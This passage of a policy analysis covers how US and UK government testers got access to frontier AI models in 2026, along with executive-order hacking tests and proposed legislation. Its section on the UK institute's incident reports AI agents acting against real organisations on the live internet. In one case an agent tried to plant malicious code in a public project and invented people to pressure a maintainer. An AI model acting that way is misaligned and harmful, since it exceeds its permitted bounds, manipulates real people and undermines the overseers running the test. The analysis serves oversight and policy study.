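| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly none |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly none, though OpenAI did not confirm it |

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the American government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies these as the three models the companies had launched two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the President. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).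 Henry de Zoete, who now directs the institute, acknowledged that it had not received Anthropic's model.

A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable concern about a model that is good at finding software flaws, because some of the flaws will be in government systems and officials need time to fix them.

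It is a weaker reason for keeping a model from a few dozen testers in an allied government, and weaker still once the model is on sale, because the institute can open an account with any chatbot the public can use. With only public access, though, the institute loses the time before launch, when a developer can most easily change the product, and the special versions that let testers attack one defence at a time.

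The official's claim about "every" model is also hard to reconcile with Astra, unless the American review of Astra had already finished. It may have. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House in late July to discuss the government's planned tests and the company's upcoming models.

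Most accounts describe a request, and the companies did not say publicly whether they felt free to refuse. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. After the export restrictions in June, both almost certainly knew that the government had stronger measures available.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the British government early access to their models without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The restored access also covered Google DeepMind, which is based in London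 but belongs to an American company.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The British testers had been without at least one of Anthropic's models for 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The reversal gave the institute no right to access, but developers could again choose to grant it, as they could in August.

### The American centre falls silent

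The American centre's access doesn't depend on a foreign government, but the centre answers to officials who can tell it what to publish. According to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November, the government hired a director in April and fired the person within days, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since doubled as acting director, and other staff have left.

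The centre's last public assessments, from July 2026, covered two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. DualChem appeared in October, but Scale AI, rather than the centre, published it. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports. By then, OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wants customers and foreign governments to trust its models benefits from a tester they trust.

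Reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing circulated in June, before the two July assessments came out. The instruction may have come later than those reports suggested, or it may not have covered Chinese models. If it did not cover them, the centre may still criticise foreign products while its findings about American ones stay private, which would strengthen the charge that its assessments serve trade policy. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

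Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this will politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, which the President has largely trusted to police itself. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, said she hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

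Others think that working closer to the President could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Its small budget makes it hard to keep people whom AI companies want to hire. The events of September lend this view some support. The centre's agreements with companies are not legally binding, but a request from a White House office led at least one of those companies to change what it did within weeks. Testers with White House backing would probably find it easier to get a model on time.

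The same events support the critics, because a White House that can open access can also close it for reasons unrelated to safety. No one has produced a result that officials changed, so the fear of altered findings remains unconfirmed. But the lack of published findings is documented, and a withheld finding is as useless as an altered one to a hospital or bank choosing between models. If closeness to the President is helping the centre, its budget should grow and its reports on American models should reappear.

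### Hacking tests under Executive Order 14409

A separate American programme has taken over some of the most sensitive testing. After Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, the Trump administration arranged new voluntary evaluations by the centre. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration also considered requiring government review of all new models. This was a reversal, as the administration had earlier scrapped security reviews as too burdensome. Executive Order 14409, which the President signed in June, kept the tests voluntary and put national-security agencies in charge of them.

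The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process is meant to work:

1. A small group of national-security officials writes classified tests of advanced hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's results make it a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer taking part lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else.
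4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before any wider release.

The September request followed the same order, with the American government first and partners afterwards. Thirty days would be long by the standards of earlier tests, in some of which the British testers had only a few days with a finished model.

On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had settled the details of the tests. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during testing. The official did not say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the finished framework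 was still not public.

A month later, in the federation's 9 October analysis, Mingyan Liu noted that the order still contained no public definition of a covered model and that there were still no published criteria for trusted partners. Liu's main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so outside experts could not catch a mistake.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the tests. These centres have staff with security clearance, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they have no stake in whether a company's model passes. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but Liu considers this manageable because the centres already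 work for the department.

The case for keeping test questions secret does not apply to the procedure, because publishing the rules for how officials reach a decision would not help an attacker. The public descriptions also cover only what a model can do. They omit how long its safeguards would hold against deliberate misuse, although doubts about safeguards were the stated reason for the export restrictions in June.

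### When the UK institute's own test went wrong

The UK institute had its own accident that summer, during a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Nine of the 10 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35.

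In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a real maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on a person being careful.

Besides the open internet access and disabled filters already described, errors in some instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected odd data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute published its report a week later and paused its riskiest hacking tests.

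AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. The institute had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in these tests. In Muncaster (2026), *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that relying on detecting trouble after the event would not be enough.

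The accident shows a danger of testing models with their defences off, and the same test becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. The institute conceded that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement soon enough.

The incident also raises the question of who checks the testers. The institute detected the problem, investigated it, chose to publish it, and decided when its work was safe to resume. It had help from the National Cyber Security Centre and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but it arranged both itself. It behaved well, and its report is franker than most companies' accounts of their own failures. But a government that gave an institute the power to demand unprotected models would be unwise to rely on every future director behaving the same way. It would need an outside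 body that could inspect the institute's security and order it to stop work.

### Would legal powers help?

The British government planned in 2024 to give the institute a legal basis, but as of November 2026 the institute still could not compel a company to share a model. On 12 October, the day the institute said it did not want to mandate requirements, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that AI developers could not be left to regulate themselves. Narayan's planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require companies that run critical infrastructure, rather than AI developers, to report security breaches involving AI. A separate bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors.

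A British power to demand models from companies would have limits. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling an AI model in Britain, but it could not cancel an American export restriction. If the two laws conflicted, a company would probably leave the British market rather than break either one.

The United States could change more, because most leading developers are there. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None was law as of 4 December.

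- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

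Schiff's bill would change the bargaining most directly, by making a model's release depend on approval. Developers can now release a model while testers are still working, so delay hurts the testers. Under the bill, a developer would have a strong reason to provide a working version early, because delay would hold up its own release. The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the company, where they would have less need to ask for a version. They could watch the company build its safeguards, and would be harder to mislead with a faulty configuration like the one that spoiled the final check on GPT-5.5.

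The liability rule would be hard to apply to government tests. In the British accident, Anthropic's model acted against strangers, but a government body had switched off the filters and connected the agent to the internet. A developer facing liability for that could reasonably refuse to hand over an unprotected model unless the state accepted responsibility for the consequences.

All three bills would put the new regulator in the department that already houses the American centre. They would make government testers less dependent on companies, but would not protect them from a President who dislikes their findings. That protection would require something like a legal duty to publish results or a director whom the White House could not dismiss within days. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, government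 testers would still have depended largely on invitations until mid-2028.
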